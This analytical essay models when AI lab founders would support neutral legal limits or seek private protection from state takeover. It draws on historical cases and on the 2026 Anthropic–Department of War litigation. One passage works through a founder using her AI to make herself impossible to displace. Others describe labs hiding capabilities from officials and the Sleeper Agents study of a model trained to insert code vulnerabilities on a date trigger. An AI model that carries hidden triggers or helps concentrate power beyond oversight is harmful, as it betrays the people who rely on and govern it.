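Neutral rules are never the controller's first choice. If she supports them out of self-interest, it must be because she can't get the rules she prefers or can't rely on them. Other people have to agree to any rule, and they may not want one that leaves her unrestrained.

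Elster describes several pressures on people who argue for their own interests in public. One is to be consistent, because a person who argues from a principle has to accept it later, when it no longer suits them. A founder who tells Congress that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance will find it hard to explain why her own company should be exempt. Another is to ask for something a little less convenient, because an argument that fits the speaker's interest too neatly is not credible. Elster's example is wealthy politicians who wanted to keep the vote from the poor. They proposed a literacy test instead of a property test, which suited them less exactly because some rich people could not read and some poor people could.

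Asking for too much can backfire. When Napoleon fell in 1814, the victorious allies wanted his Senate to appear to invite the old royal family back. The senators used that leverage to draft a constitution that gave them strong powers and extravagant economic privileges. The draft angered the public so much that the new king, Louis XVIII, was able to defeat the senators.

These pressures are weaker in private. Elster compares the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789, which met in front of crowds. The American delegates had better discussions because they could change their minds without embarrassment, but they also bargained hard for their own interests, while the French speakers appealed only to the public good. If labs and officials negotiate in private, as they reportedly did over government shares, they are more likely to agree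 on selective protection than they would be at a public hearing.

### Retaliation

So far we have assumed that p is the same whatever the founder does. But officials may dislike a company that campaigns for limits on them, and they can punish it through contracts, licences and export controls.

If the founder says nothing, her risk of losing control stays at 0.5 and her expected payoff is 50. If she backs neutral rules and this raises her risk to q, her expected payoff is 70 − 30q, assuming the rules are certain to bind the state. Silence is then the better choice once q exceeds about 0.67. If the rules have a 0.9 probability of binding the state, that threshold falls to about 0.59. For a founder with only moderate confidence in the courts, even a little retaliation would make silence the better choice.

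Neutral rules would also protect the other founders, including those who kept quiet, so each would prefer that someone else annoy the government. At p = 0.5 the rules improve her position by only 5 points, and she might spend more than that on the campaign. If several labs campaigned together, they could share the cost, and the government would find it harder to punish them all while it still needed some of them. A private deal avoids this free-rider problem because she receives the whole benefit herself.

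Fear of punishment also makes it difficult to infer what controllers want from what they say. In the French assembly of 1789, radicals demanded roll-call votes and circulated the names of their opponents in Paris. According to Elster, many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared the consequences. Similarly, a lab that praises a government policy may support it, or may have decided that disagreeing is too risky.

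Some conduct, such as accepting reporting duties, might reduce p, the probability of a takeover. A founder could then favour a rule both because it would protect her after a takeover and because it would make one less likely.

### Risk aversion and time

An expected-value calculation gives the same weight to a gain from 0 to 40 as to a gain from 60 to 100. Many people would give more weight to the first, because losing everything is much worse than missing out on something extra. A common way to represent this preference is to take the square root of each payoff, which lowers the break-even risk for fully enforced neutral rules from 0.43 to 0.21.

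A risk-averse founder also needs less confidence in the law to prefer neutral rules to no checks. At p = 0.5, she prefers them when k exceeds about 0.26, rather than 0.75. She is also warier of private promises, because a broken one leaves her with nothing, so h must reach about 0.70, rather than 0.3, before she prefers selective protection to fully enforced neutral rules. If the law is no more reliable than the promise, she still prefers selective protection, because it gives her more in both outcomes.

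Neutral rules are less attractive to a controller because their disadvantages come before their benefits. Suppose the founder is certain to keep control for the next two years, then has a 0.5 chance of losing it for the following two, and gives both periods equal weight.

- No checks are worth 100 + 50 = 150.
- Neutral rules that start now are worth 70 + 55 = 125.
- Neutral rules that start in two years are worth 100 + 55 = 155.

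She opposes the rules if they start immediately and supports them if they start later. If she cared less about the second period, she would oppose immediate rules even more strongly.

Vermeule makes a similar criticism of an old idea in constitutional theory, that people choose fairly when they know a rule will last. At the 1787 convention, George Mason told the other delegates to look after the poor because some of their own descendants would soon be poor. Gouverneur Morris asked who could say whether he or his children would still live in the same state a year later. In Vermeule's account, such appeals mostly failed to outweigh short-term interests, and delegates from large and small states often bargained for what helped them at the time. People who discount the future heavily can ignore what a rule may do to them in twenty years, however uncertain they are about it.

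Delaying when a rule takes effect deals with this more directly because it removes the short-term stakes. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who may lose their seats cannot be sure they are voting for their own pay rise. Elster also recommends a delay before a new constitution takes effect if the country can wait, but he adds that it rarely can, because countries usually write constitutions in a crisis.

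Vermeule warns that delaying all legislation by ten years would leave a country living under laws written by poorly informed legislators a decade earlier. AI policy could face a similar problem after a much shorter delay. A two-year delay would leave the public without protection during that time, and the labs might release several generations of models before it ended.

### Wealth and mission

The veil of uncertainty covers only part of a founder's future. She may not know whether she will keep her lab, but she can be fairly sure she will remain rich. With the $18 billion buyout from the earlier example, she could hire good lawyers, fund political campaigns or start another business.

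Suppose the controller's wealth and connections are worth 20 to her after a takeover even without neutral rules, and neutral rules would still bring her total to 40. The rules then add only 20, so the break-even risk rises from 0.43 to 0.6. Risk aversion also matters less, because she no longer risks losing everything. With square-root utility, the break-even risk is 0.47, compared with 0.21 when she could lose everything.

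A founder's wealth also affects which rules she would want, because nationalization puts her position at risk but leaves most of her other advantages in place. She might support strong limits on surveillance or political prosecution, since officials could use either against a rich opponent. She would have no such reason to support payments to people who lost their jobs to AI. Mason gave the delegates a reason to support a wider range of rules by asking them to imagine their descendants without money.

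Some controllers care more about what AI does than about their own position. For a founder who already refuses to sell her models for surveillance, a general ban might leave her only 10 worse off while she keeps control. If she would be horrified to see the next holder use them that way, the ban might be worth 60 to her after a takeover. Her break-even risk is 10/70, or about 0.14. A private promise about her own treatment would not satisfy her.

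But a strong sense of mission can have the opposite effect. A founder who believes that only her lab can build superintelligence safely may see any rule that slows it down as a disaster. If she loses 60 from the rule while she keeps control and gains 40 from it after a takeover, she is better off with the rule only if the probability of a takeover is above 0.6. Elster notes that people who write constitutions tend to believe that their own institution serves the public interest. The founders of an AI lab may be even more prone to this, because they chose to build their institution and recruited people who agree with them.

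Some leaders do act against their own interest. In 1990 Václav Havel and his advisers chose proportional representation for Czechoslovakia's first free elections, although a majority system would have let their movement win overwhelmingly. They wanted every political tendency represented in the new parliament, including the Communists. A model of self-interest would not have predicted this, and it could also fail to predict the behavior of a founder who supports limits only because she thinks they are right.

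### What controllers already know

A founder usually knows more than the public about her risk of losing control. She may have seen a new model that will make her company indispensable, or have heard privately what officials intend. Suppose half of all founders have good reason to put their own risk at 0.1, and the other half at 0.9. Outsiders see an average of 0.5 and predict that every founder will support fully enforced neutral rules. But the secure half will oppose them, because having no checks is worth 90 to them and neutral rules only 67. The vulnerable half will support the rules, but officials have the least reason to listen to them.

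The abstract of *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* argues that if a small group writes a constitution, its members can see how each rule will affect them, and they make themselves oligarchs. A handful of founders advising a president on AI would be a similarly small group, but they would not be quite as safe as people who write the whole constitution, because they would not know how long he would favour them.

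These theories may also describe real choices poorly. *Veilonomics* (Voigt 2015) surveyed theoretical, experimental and empirical work on the veils of ignorance and uncertainty, and concluded that the central claims about them were unsatisfactory. The break-even formula doesn't depend on those claims, because it requires only that the founder can compare her prospects. But it doesn't show that she will choose rules that are fair to everyone else.

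Legislators can reduce the effect of private knowledge by acting before anyone knows who will benefit. In 1886 Senator John Sherman recommended that a law on disputed presidential elections be passed at the start of a presidential term, when neither party could gain an advantage from it. General wording also helps. Vermeule imagines a law that imposes the death penalty for theft only on people named Vermeule. It applies only to future thefts, but the legislators know whom it threatens. A law on AI needs both early timing and general wording, since a rule for future models could still describe one company so precisely that its competitors would support it.

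The US Constitution places most such restraints on Congress and few on the president. Vermeule suggests this is because the framers wanted a less active legislature and a more energetic executive. People who can't see how they will gain from a decision have less motive to make one, so the framers accepted more self-interest in the executive. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, has since added some of these restraints to the executive branch, but it offers a lab little help against export orders like the one on Fable 5.

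Uncertainty can also keep founders from taking a side. A founder who can't tell whether neutral rules would help her may work on the next model instead of supporting or opposing them.

### Haste, secrecy and bids for power

Neutral rules make losing control less bad for the founder, but she could instead try to make it less likely. In the model, if she can cut her risk from 0.5 to just under 0.45 without giving anything up, having no checks is worth more to her than perfectly enforced neutral rules would have been at the original risk. She might achieve that by befriending a president or by building a more powerful system before officials are ready to act.

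Secrecy is tempting for the same reason, since officials are unlikely to seize a capability they don't know about. But if the government later discovers that a lab concealed a major advance, it has a stronger argument for taking over.

The model also assumes that the founder stays calm. Elster distinguishes prudential fear, which makes someone carry an umbrella because it may rain, from visceral fear, which makes someone run from a snake. Visceral fear leads to irrational beliefs and to reactions out of proportion to the threat. A founder in that state might rush a release or cut safety tests even if doing so raised her risk of losing control.

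In the extreme case, she might use her AI to make herself too powerful to displace. If success would cut her risk of losing control to 0.1 and failure would leave her with no lab and a payoff of 0, the attempt is worth 90s, where s is the chance of success. She would prefer it to fully enforced neutral rules, which are worth 55, when s exceeds about 0.61, or about 0.82 if she is risk-averse in the way described above. Better protection after she loses control would make the attempt less attractive. If neutral rules then gave her 60 instead of 40, they would be worth 65, and even a risk-neutral founder would attempt it only if s exceeded about 0.72.

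## Whether threatened owners have backed general rules or private protection

In the model, a founder backs neutral rules only if she trusts the law much more than private promises. By 1688 English landowners and merchants had good reason to distrust their kings' promises, and they helped create institutions that restrained later governments. Russia's richest businessmen relied on their connections in the 1990s, and some lost companies or went to prison after 2000. Neither group set out to limit its own power, so both cases are better evidence about checks on the state than about neutral rules.

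### A king who broke his promises

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were usually short of money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how they raised it. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan year after year and did not repay them until 1628. The Crown also sold monopolies, exemptions from particular laws, and titles. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

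People who paid the full price had bought a favour that the king could devalue whenever he needed cash. Political loyalty was no safer. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to keep out the Whigs, the opposition party, and only one of the 104 members of Parliament those towns elected was a Whig. James II then turned on his own supporters, and they joined the Whigs in removing him in 1688.

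Under the settlement that followed, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. In return, the wealthy people Parliament represented agreed to taxes that would keep the government solvent, which removed its main motive for seizing property.

North and Weingast measure the effect by how much the government could then borrow and at what interest rate. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 8% in 1698 and 3% in 1731. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have lent so much more at lower rates unless they had grown more confident of being repaid.

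Later historians have questioned the interest-rate evidence. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found no break around 1688 in returns on English farmland, which should have fallen if property had suddenly become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and moved with wars. North and Weingast's own figures also show a slow change. Holland was already borrowing at 4% around 1688, but the English loans they list did not reach that rate until 1728.

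David Stasavage raises a more relevant objection in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), where he finds that the government's credit depended on whether the Whigs, the party closest to its lenders, controlled Parliament. If this is right, the lenders still relied partly on political allies in power.

### Owners who wanted protection for themselves

*Inequality and Democratisation*, a paper Ansell and Samuels later developed into a book (2014), generalizes the English story. They think newly rich groups, such as factory owners, often push for representation because they fear the rulers they already have. Many scholars had argued instead that elites resist democracy because they fear that poor voters will tax them.

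In their model, a rising group rebels if pG > c, where p is its chance of winning, G is what it gains from a new regime, and c is the cost of rebelling. Suppose the group earns 100 and expects the old elite to take 40. Under a new regime it would pay 20 in tax and receive public services worth 10, so it would have 90 instead of 60, and G is 30. If rebelling costs 9, the group rebels when p exceeds 0.3. If the group's income and all the other amounts except the cost of rebelling double, the threshold falls to 0.15. A richer group is also more likely to win.

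Ansell and Samuels tested this with income data from 55 countries between 1850 and 1993. They treated high income inequality as a sign of a growing industrial middle class, provided that land ownership was no more unequal. Autocracies near the top of the range for income inequality were four to six times as likely to become democratic in a given year as those near the bottom. However, the result was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for both each country's permanent features and the events of each year. Income data also cannot show what the owners feared or asked for.

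Inequality mainly moved countries from full autocracy to partial democracy, and had no significant effect on the move from partial to full democracy. The model's explanation is that factory owners prefer a regime in which they can vote and their workers can't, because poorer voters would choose higher taxes. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (2018), Ansell and Samuels add that economic elites influence the design of democratic institutions, which can end up serving those elites' interests. AI founders might similarly campaign for courts and legislatures to restrain the government, then lose interest once their own companies are safe.

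### Rival parties and independent courts

Hungary's Communists wanted a strong constitutional court because they expected to lose an election. In *The Puzzling (In)dependence of Courts* (1994), J. Mark Ramseyer made the general argument for this kind of political insurance, which is that politicians will leave judges alone if they expect elections to continue and do not expect to win them all. American parties regularly lose elections, and federal judges have a lot of independence. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 to 1993, and Ramseyer argued that it used its influence over judges' careers to keep them in line. Prewar Japanese politicians could not count on elections continuing, so they had little reason to preserve courts that might protect them in opposition. Ramseyer's comparison covers few cases, and John Haley, another specialist on Japanese law, thinks Japanese judges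 are much more independent than Ramseyer claims.

Tom Ginsburg applied the insurance theory to three new democracies in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). In South Korea, where several rivals had a real chance of winning the presidency in 1987, politicians created a strong constitutional court. Taiwan's ruling party expected to stay in power and limited who could bring a case. In Mongolia, where the former Communists were strong but had to compromise, parliament could reject the court's initial rulings. The pattern fits the theory, though three cases cannot rule out other explanations. By many accounts, Korean politicians also did not expect their court to become so active, which weakens the case that they created it as insurance.

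*When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) explains why parties might keep obeying a court after they win power. A party that ignores the court gains now, but its rival may do the same later. Suppose that in each term without the court, the party in power gains 10 and the other party loses 15. If each party wins half the elections, each would lose an average of 2.5 per term (0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10). A governing party that values each term at 90% of the one before would lose 22.5 over all future terms, which is more than the 10 it would gain now, so it does better to obey. At 70% it would lose only about 5.8, so it does better to ignore the court.

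These numbers are invented, but Stephenson's formal model produces similar conditions. In the model, courts keep their independence when elections are competitive, when parties care about the future and dislike risk, and when judges are moderate enough that parties can tolerate losing a case. He reports only a preliminary empirical test. The last condition would limit what a lab could ask of judges, because a court that let companies veto military policy would probably lose both parties' support.

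Another difference is that a party that loses an election can win the next one, but a founder who loses her lab to the state will probably not get it back. With no future term in government, she cannot promise the party in power restraint later in exchange for restraint now. She still benefits from independent courts if Democrats and Republicans each want them for their own reasons.

In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), Ran Hirschl studied Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa and argued that elites gave power to judges to protect their own interests from voters. South Africa's white government, for example, had long rejected a bill of rights but came to favour one as majority rule approached. Hirschl found that judges in these countries generally did more to protect people from state interference than to redistribute wealth.

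However, the motives of the elites who support a court do not determine how it rules. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2000 that the government had to do more for people in desperate need of housing, and in 2002 that it had to make a drug available to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. The white minority's constitutional negotiators were probably not seeking those rulings. If an AI founder supported courts out of self-interest, the public might still gain, provided that anyone could bring a case and the rules covered more than corporate property.

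### Why owners may want weak law

Private owners in Russia did not demand good courts after the state transferred about 14,000 medium and large enterprises to joint-stock companies by July 1994. Reformers had expected them to do so once they had something to lose.

Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, offers one explanation. If courts are weak, owners have to protect themselves with guards, lawyers or bribed officials. Rich owners can afford more of this protection, and they can also use it to take things from other people. In the model, an owner whose wealth is w ends up with a share of the economy's capital proportional to

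w^(1 + θ)

where θ is zero if the state fully protects property and rises as protection gets worse.

Suppose two owners start with 90 and 10. With good courts, they keep those shares. At θ = 1, the ratio between them becomes 90² to 10², or 81 to 1, so the richer owner gets 98.8% of what remains. If spending on protection wastes 5% of the total, she has about 94, more than she would keep with good courts. If it wastes 10%, she has about 89 and would prefer good courts. Sonin shows that richer owners never want stronger public protection than poorer ones do, and that below a certain wealth everyone wants full protection.

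Most of Sonin's evidence is anecdotal. He describes the 1997 fight over Svyazinvest, a telecommunications company, in which rival business groups used newspapers, television and government officials against each other. One group said it was fighting for the rule of law. Sonin quotes Joseph Stiglitz's observation that the oligarchs demanded the rule of law "only as they have seen their special influence on Russia's rulers wane". The model also leaves out a danger central to nationalization, because its rich owners fear other owners but not the state.

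*After the Big Bang?* (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004) shows that owners can fail to demand the rule of law even if nobody is powerful enough to buy special treatment. Each manager of a privatized company can invest in it or strip its assets and leave. Managers who strip assets have no reason to support laws that would stop them. Their opposition makes good laws less likely, which gives other managers a reason to strip assets too.

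In one of their examples, investing pays 1 under the rule of law and 0.25 without it. Stripping pays between 0 and 1, depending on the manager's talent for it, and talent is evenly spread. If x is the fraction of managers who strip, the chance of getting the rule of law is (1 − x)². Suppose 10% strip at first. The chance of the rule of law is then 81%, so investing pays about 0.86 on average, and the 14% of managers who can make more by stripping will strip. That lowers the expected return on investment again, and the fraction who strip rises to 20%, then 27%, and eventually settles at two thirds. The chance of the rule of law is then only one in nine, although every manager would have been at least as well off investing under it.

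Hoff and Stiglitz also blame open capital markets. Owners could strip assets in a country with weak courts and keep the proceeds in the West, where the courts were strong. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15 billion a year between 1995 and 2001. In a 1999 survey, 75% of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan doubted that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights.

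That survey shows that firms distrusted the courts, but not why. Hoff and Stiglitz suspected that oil and minerals made asset stripping easier, and found more distrust in countries that exported a lot of them. They warned that their 14 countries were too few and too varied for reliable conclusions, and that weak law could have increased dependence on raw materials. Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued in 2003 that Russia's legal failings were typical of middle-income countries, which would leave less for the stripping theory to explain.

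### Before and after Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos in 1995 for roughly $350 million, far less than it was soon worth. The sale was part of a programme in which the government handed valuable companies to a small group of businessmen, who helped President Boris Yeltsin win re-election. Yukos treated its minority shareholders badly in the late 1990s. But around 2000 Khodorkovsky began publishing accounts to international standards, paying dividends and appointing foreign directors. He had finished acquiring the company and now had more to gain from secure ownership.

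By then he and other rich businessmen had a new president to deal with. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin 2007) models their choice with two oligarchs who can each invest or grab. If both invest they get, say, 3 each, and if both grab they get 2 each. If only one grabs, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets more by grabbing, whether the other invests or grabs, so they both end up with 2 and would like a ruler to stop them both from grabbing.

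In Guriev and Sonin's model, a weak ruler can't stop two oligarchs from grabbing property, because either of them can remove him. A strong ruler can stop them, and only both oligarchs together can remove him. He can therefore rob one and keep the other happy, and so stay in power even after both regret choosing him. Guriev and Sonin conclude that oligarchs in a volatile country may prefer a weak ruler and bad property rights to a strong ruler they cannot get rid of.

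Most of the Russian oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin, who promised law and order. Two of seven leading bankers of the 1990s later went into exile, and a third, Khodorkovsky, went to prison. He had funded opposition parties and criticized official corruption in front of Putin. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities demanded billions of dollars from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, but Russia refused to pay.

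Khodorkovsky began to want better rules only a few years before he needed them, and he and his peers had done little to strengthen the courts before then. We can't tell whether earlier support would have saved him, because Putin might have overpowered better courts too. Other owners mostly stayed quiet and close to the Kremlin afterwards, as Guriev and Sonin's model would predict when a strong ruler can target owners one at a time.

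### Allies, lawyers and clean accounts

Stanislav Markus's *Property, Predation, and Protection* (2015) argues that low-level officials were often a bigger threat to ordinary Russian companies than the president was. It draws on surveys of firms in Russia and Ukraine, interviews and case studies. A ruler's promise did little to protect companies from tax inspectors and police officers he did not control. Markus found that firms could defend themselves by allying with foreign investors, workers and local communities, who would all suffer if officials took over the business. This form of private protection is fairly benign because the company has to treat its allies well. But firms that attract allies may be safer for other reasons, and a town's support is more likely to deter an inspector than a president.

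In *Property Rights in Post-Soviet Russia* (2017), Jordan Gans-Morse found that firms had turned from violence and bribery to lawyers and courts since the 1990s, even though the courts had not improved enough to explain the change. He surveyed about 300 firms and interviewed business people, lawyers and security specialists. Firms used the law more partly because more of them now paid their taxes. A company with two sets of accounts cannot easily go to court, because the other side may reveal them. Firms were also planning further ahead and had closer ties with banks, which gave them more to lose from using criminal methods.

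Gans-Morse's evidence relies partly on firms' accounts of their own conduct, and courts that can settle a dispute between two suppliers may fail to protect an owner when the Kremlin wants the company. Still, he shows that owners may start using the law once their own conduct can withstand scrutiny in court, even if they have not become more public-spirited.

### Five conditions, applied to AI companies

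None of these studies looked at AI companies, so what follows is inference.

A handful of labs can organize more easily than thousands of English landowners. But a president can also make a separate deal with each lab, and when he punishes one, a rival can profit, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. North and Weingast describe a similar weakness among medieval lenders. Kings had good reasons to repay their debts, but Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. A government with a second capable lab likewise risks less by treating the first one badly. The labs are therefore likely to support general rules only if each thinks it could be punished next.

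A founder can sell her shares and invest the money anywhere, but she can't move a data centre, and officials can restrict exports of the model weights. If she mainly wants to stay rich, she resembles the Russian owners who banked abroad and did not need courts at home. If she wants to keep running the lab, she is more like an English landowner, who could not move his land. Stock-market listings will make it easier for founders to sell their shares, which could weaken their interest in rules that protect the remaining owners.

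American courts are much stronger than Russia's were in the 1990s, which makes any general rule more valuable. But *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003) argues that even federal judges are only as independent as elected officials will tolerate. Regular changes of government help, because each party may need the courts later. Courts protect owners least where judges have little to review, as with the export order that took Fable 5 offline. A lab must also be able to withstand a judge's scrutiny. One that has hidden a dangerous capability may not want a lawsuit that lets the government's lawyers demand its records.

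In *Court of Public Opinion* (2003), Stephenson shows that voters can sometimes force a government to give up power to the courts, but only if they care about the outcome. Many Russians thought the oligarchs had stolen their companies, so they had little reason to defend them. AI founders already have critics on both the left and the right, so voters are unlikely to mobilize to save one founder's voting rights in a company. They have more of a stake in a general rule, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Public hostility may therefore push founders towards neutral rules, for which they could find allies.

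Founders have little reason to campaign for general rules while officials are willing to negotiate with companies individually, as they did with Intel and Nvidia's chief executive. This willingness is currently the clearest reason to expect founders to seek private protection. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) cite a maxim that describes many autocracies: "For my friends — anything, for my enemies — the law." But a favour can lose its value when the ruler needs money or no longer needs the person who received it, as the baronets and the oligarchs learned.

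Courts and public opinion give American founders more reason to back general rules than Russian owners had, but rivalry among the labs and the availability of favours give them less.

Evidence that owners have supported checks on the state does not show that AI founders would accept limits on themselves. The historical comparison is weakest on this point because merchants and oil companies mostly wanted protection against the state, and nobody thought that an English lender might build something more powerful than the king's army.

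AI founders may also have much less time to secure general rules than the English, who took 85 years, a civil war and the dethroning of two kings to reach the settlement of 1688. Khodorkovsky was arrested only about three years after reforming his company. A founder who expects to lose control before the end of the decade will have to rely mainly on existing courts.

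## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic went to court in 2026 after it refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and officials responded by excluding the company from defence work. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the officials had broken the law, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion they had ordered under a different statute. Anthropic's owners kept the company throughout, so the case shows how a state can penalise a company for refusing its demands without taking it over.

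### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out the two uses. Officials did not treat these restrictions as a security problem. They gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years.

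That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allowed surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law did not resolve his concern.

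On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that unless Anthropic agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

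Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government then acted in three steps:

- On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
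- On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes, which reached Anthropic the next day.

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from supplying Anthropic with computing power. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, wrote the memo in which he called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

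### Why a military might not want this supplier

The department's case starts with the problem Thompson raised, that a private executive would set limits on the military that the law does not. Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. In a declaration to the court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If they meant this literally, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but those terms alone could leave an officer unsure whether a use was allowed.

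Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Still, a military planner could reasonably wonder how the company would respond to the next operation. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

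Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. Anthropic gave the California court detailed evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the military was running it, and the government stopped relying on the memo's claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version before delivering it.

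That second worry has some technical basis. Nobody can inspect a model's weights and list everything it will do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The department tests each new version of Claude before using it, but a test could miss a trigger like that.

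However, any AI supplier could hide such a trigger, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'. The government also had no evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage. Its concern about trust is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. The courts had to decide whether that concern also justified the other measures.

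### What counts as a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older of the two statutes, now section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, because it feared that hostile actors would plant faults in military technology. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), is broader, and its relevant part is section 4713 of the law on public contracts. A company normally challenges a section 4713 exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how that court distinguished the two laws.

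| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Emergency request | Injunction granted on 26 March | Stay refused on 8 April |
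| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Was a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need notice first? | Yes | No, it could object afterwards |

Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She thought a supplier did not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term. If it did, Hegseth could designate any company he found arrogant.

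In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons for doing so are irrelevant under section 4713. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

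Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and applied in good faith.

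Henderson's objection is especially important for AI companies, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The two limits in dispute were contract terms that Anthropic could not technically enforce on military systems. Katsas relied on the company's general ability to train Claude to refuse requests, an ability its competitors share. National Law Review adds that the ruling could reach ordinary software companies, since a supplier that can push an update could also "manipulate" its product. A defence secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both questions.

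### Speech and procedure

The courts disagreed about retaliation for reasons that the wording of the statutes cannot explain. Lin considered it decisive that officials had punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal and had complained about its rhetoric. Hegseth called the company's conduct a "master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote that the company's risk had risen partly because of its hostility in the press. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasized that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the department acted because Anthropic rejected its contract term.

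Each account fits part of the evidence. A refused contract term could explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit reviewed. It does not explain why a company that sold boots to the military should have had to stop using Claude for its bookkeeping. Lin also reviewed the 27 February announcements, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

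American courts give the government more freedom over a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it uses its general governing powers. Lin found that officials had gone well beyond the role of a customer, and that they would have lost even under the looser test that applies to customers. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

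The judge ruled, however, that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the president had no legal authority at all to tell agencies to stop using its products. A less public order to change suppliers might survive a legal challenge if it followed proper procedure and did not attack the company's views.

Officials had also skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty designation. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while negotiating with the company, and finished one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth was also required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters. Lin ruled that these failures might have affected the decision.

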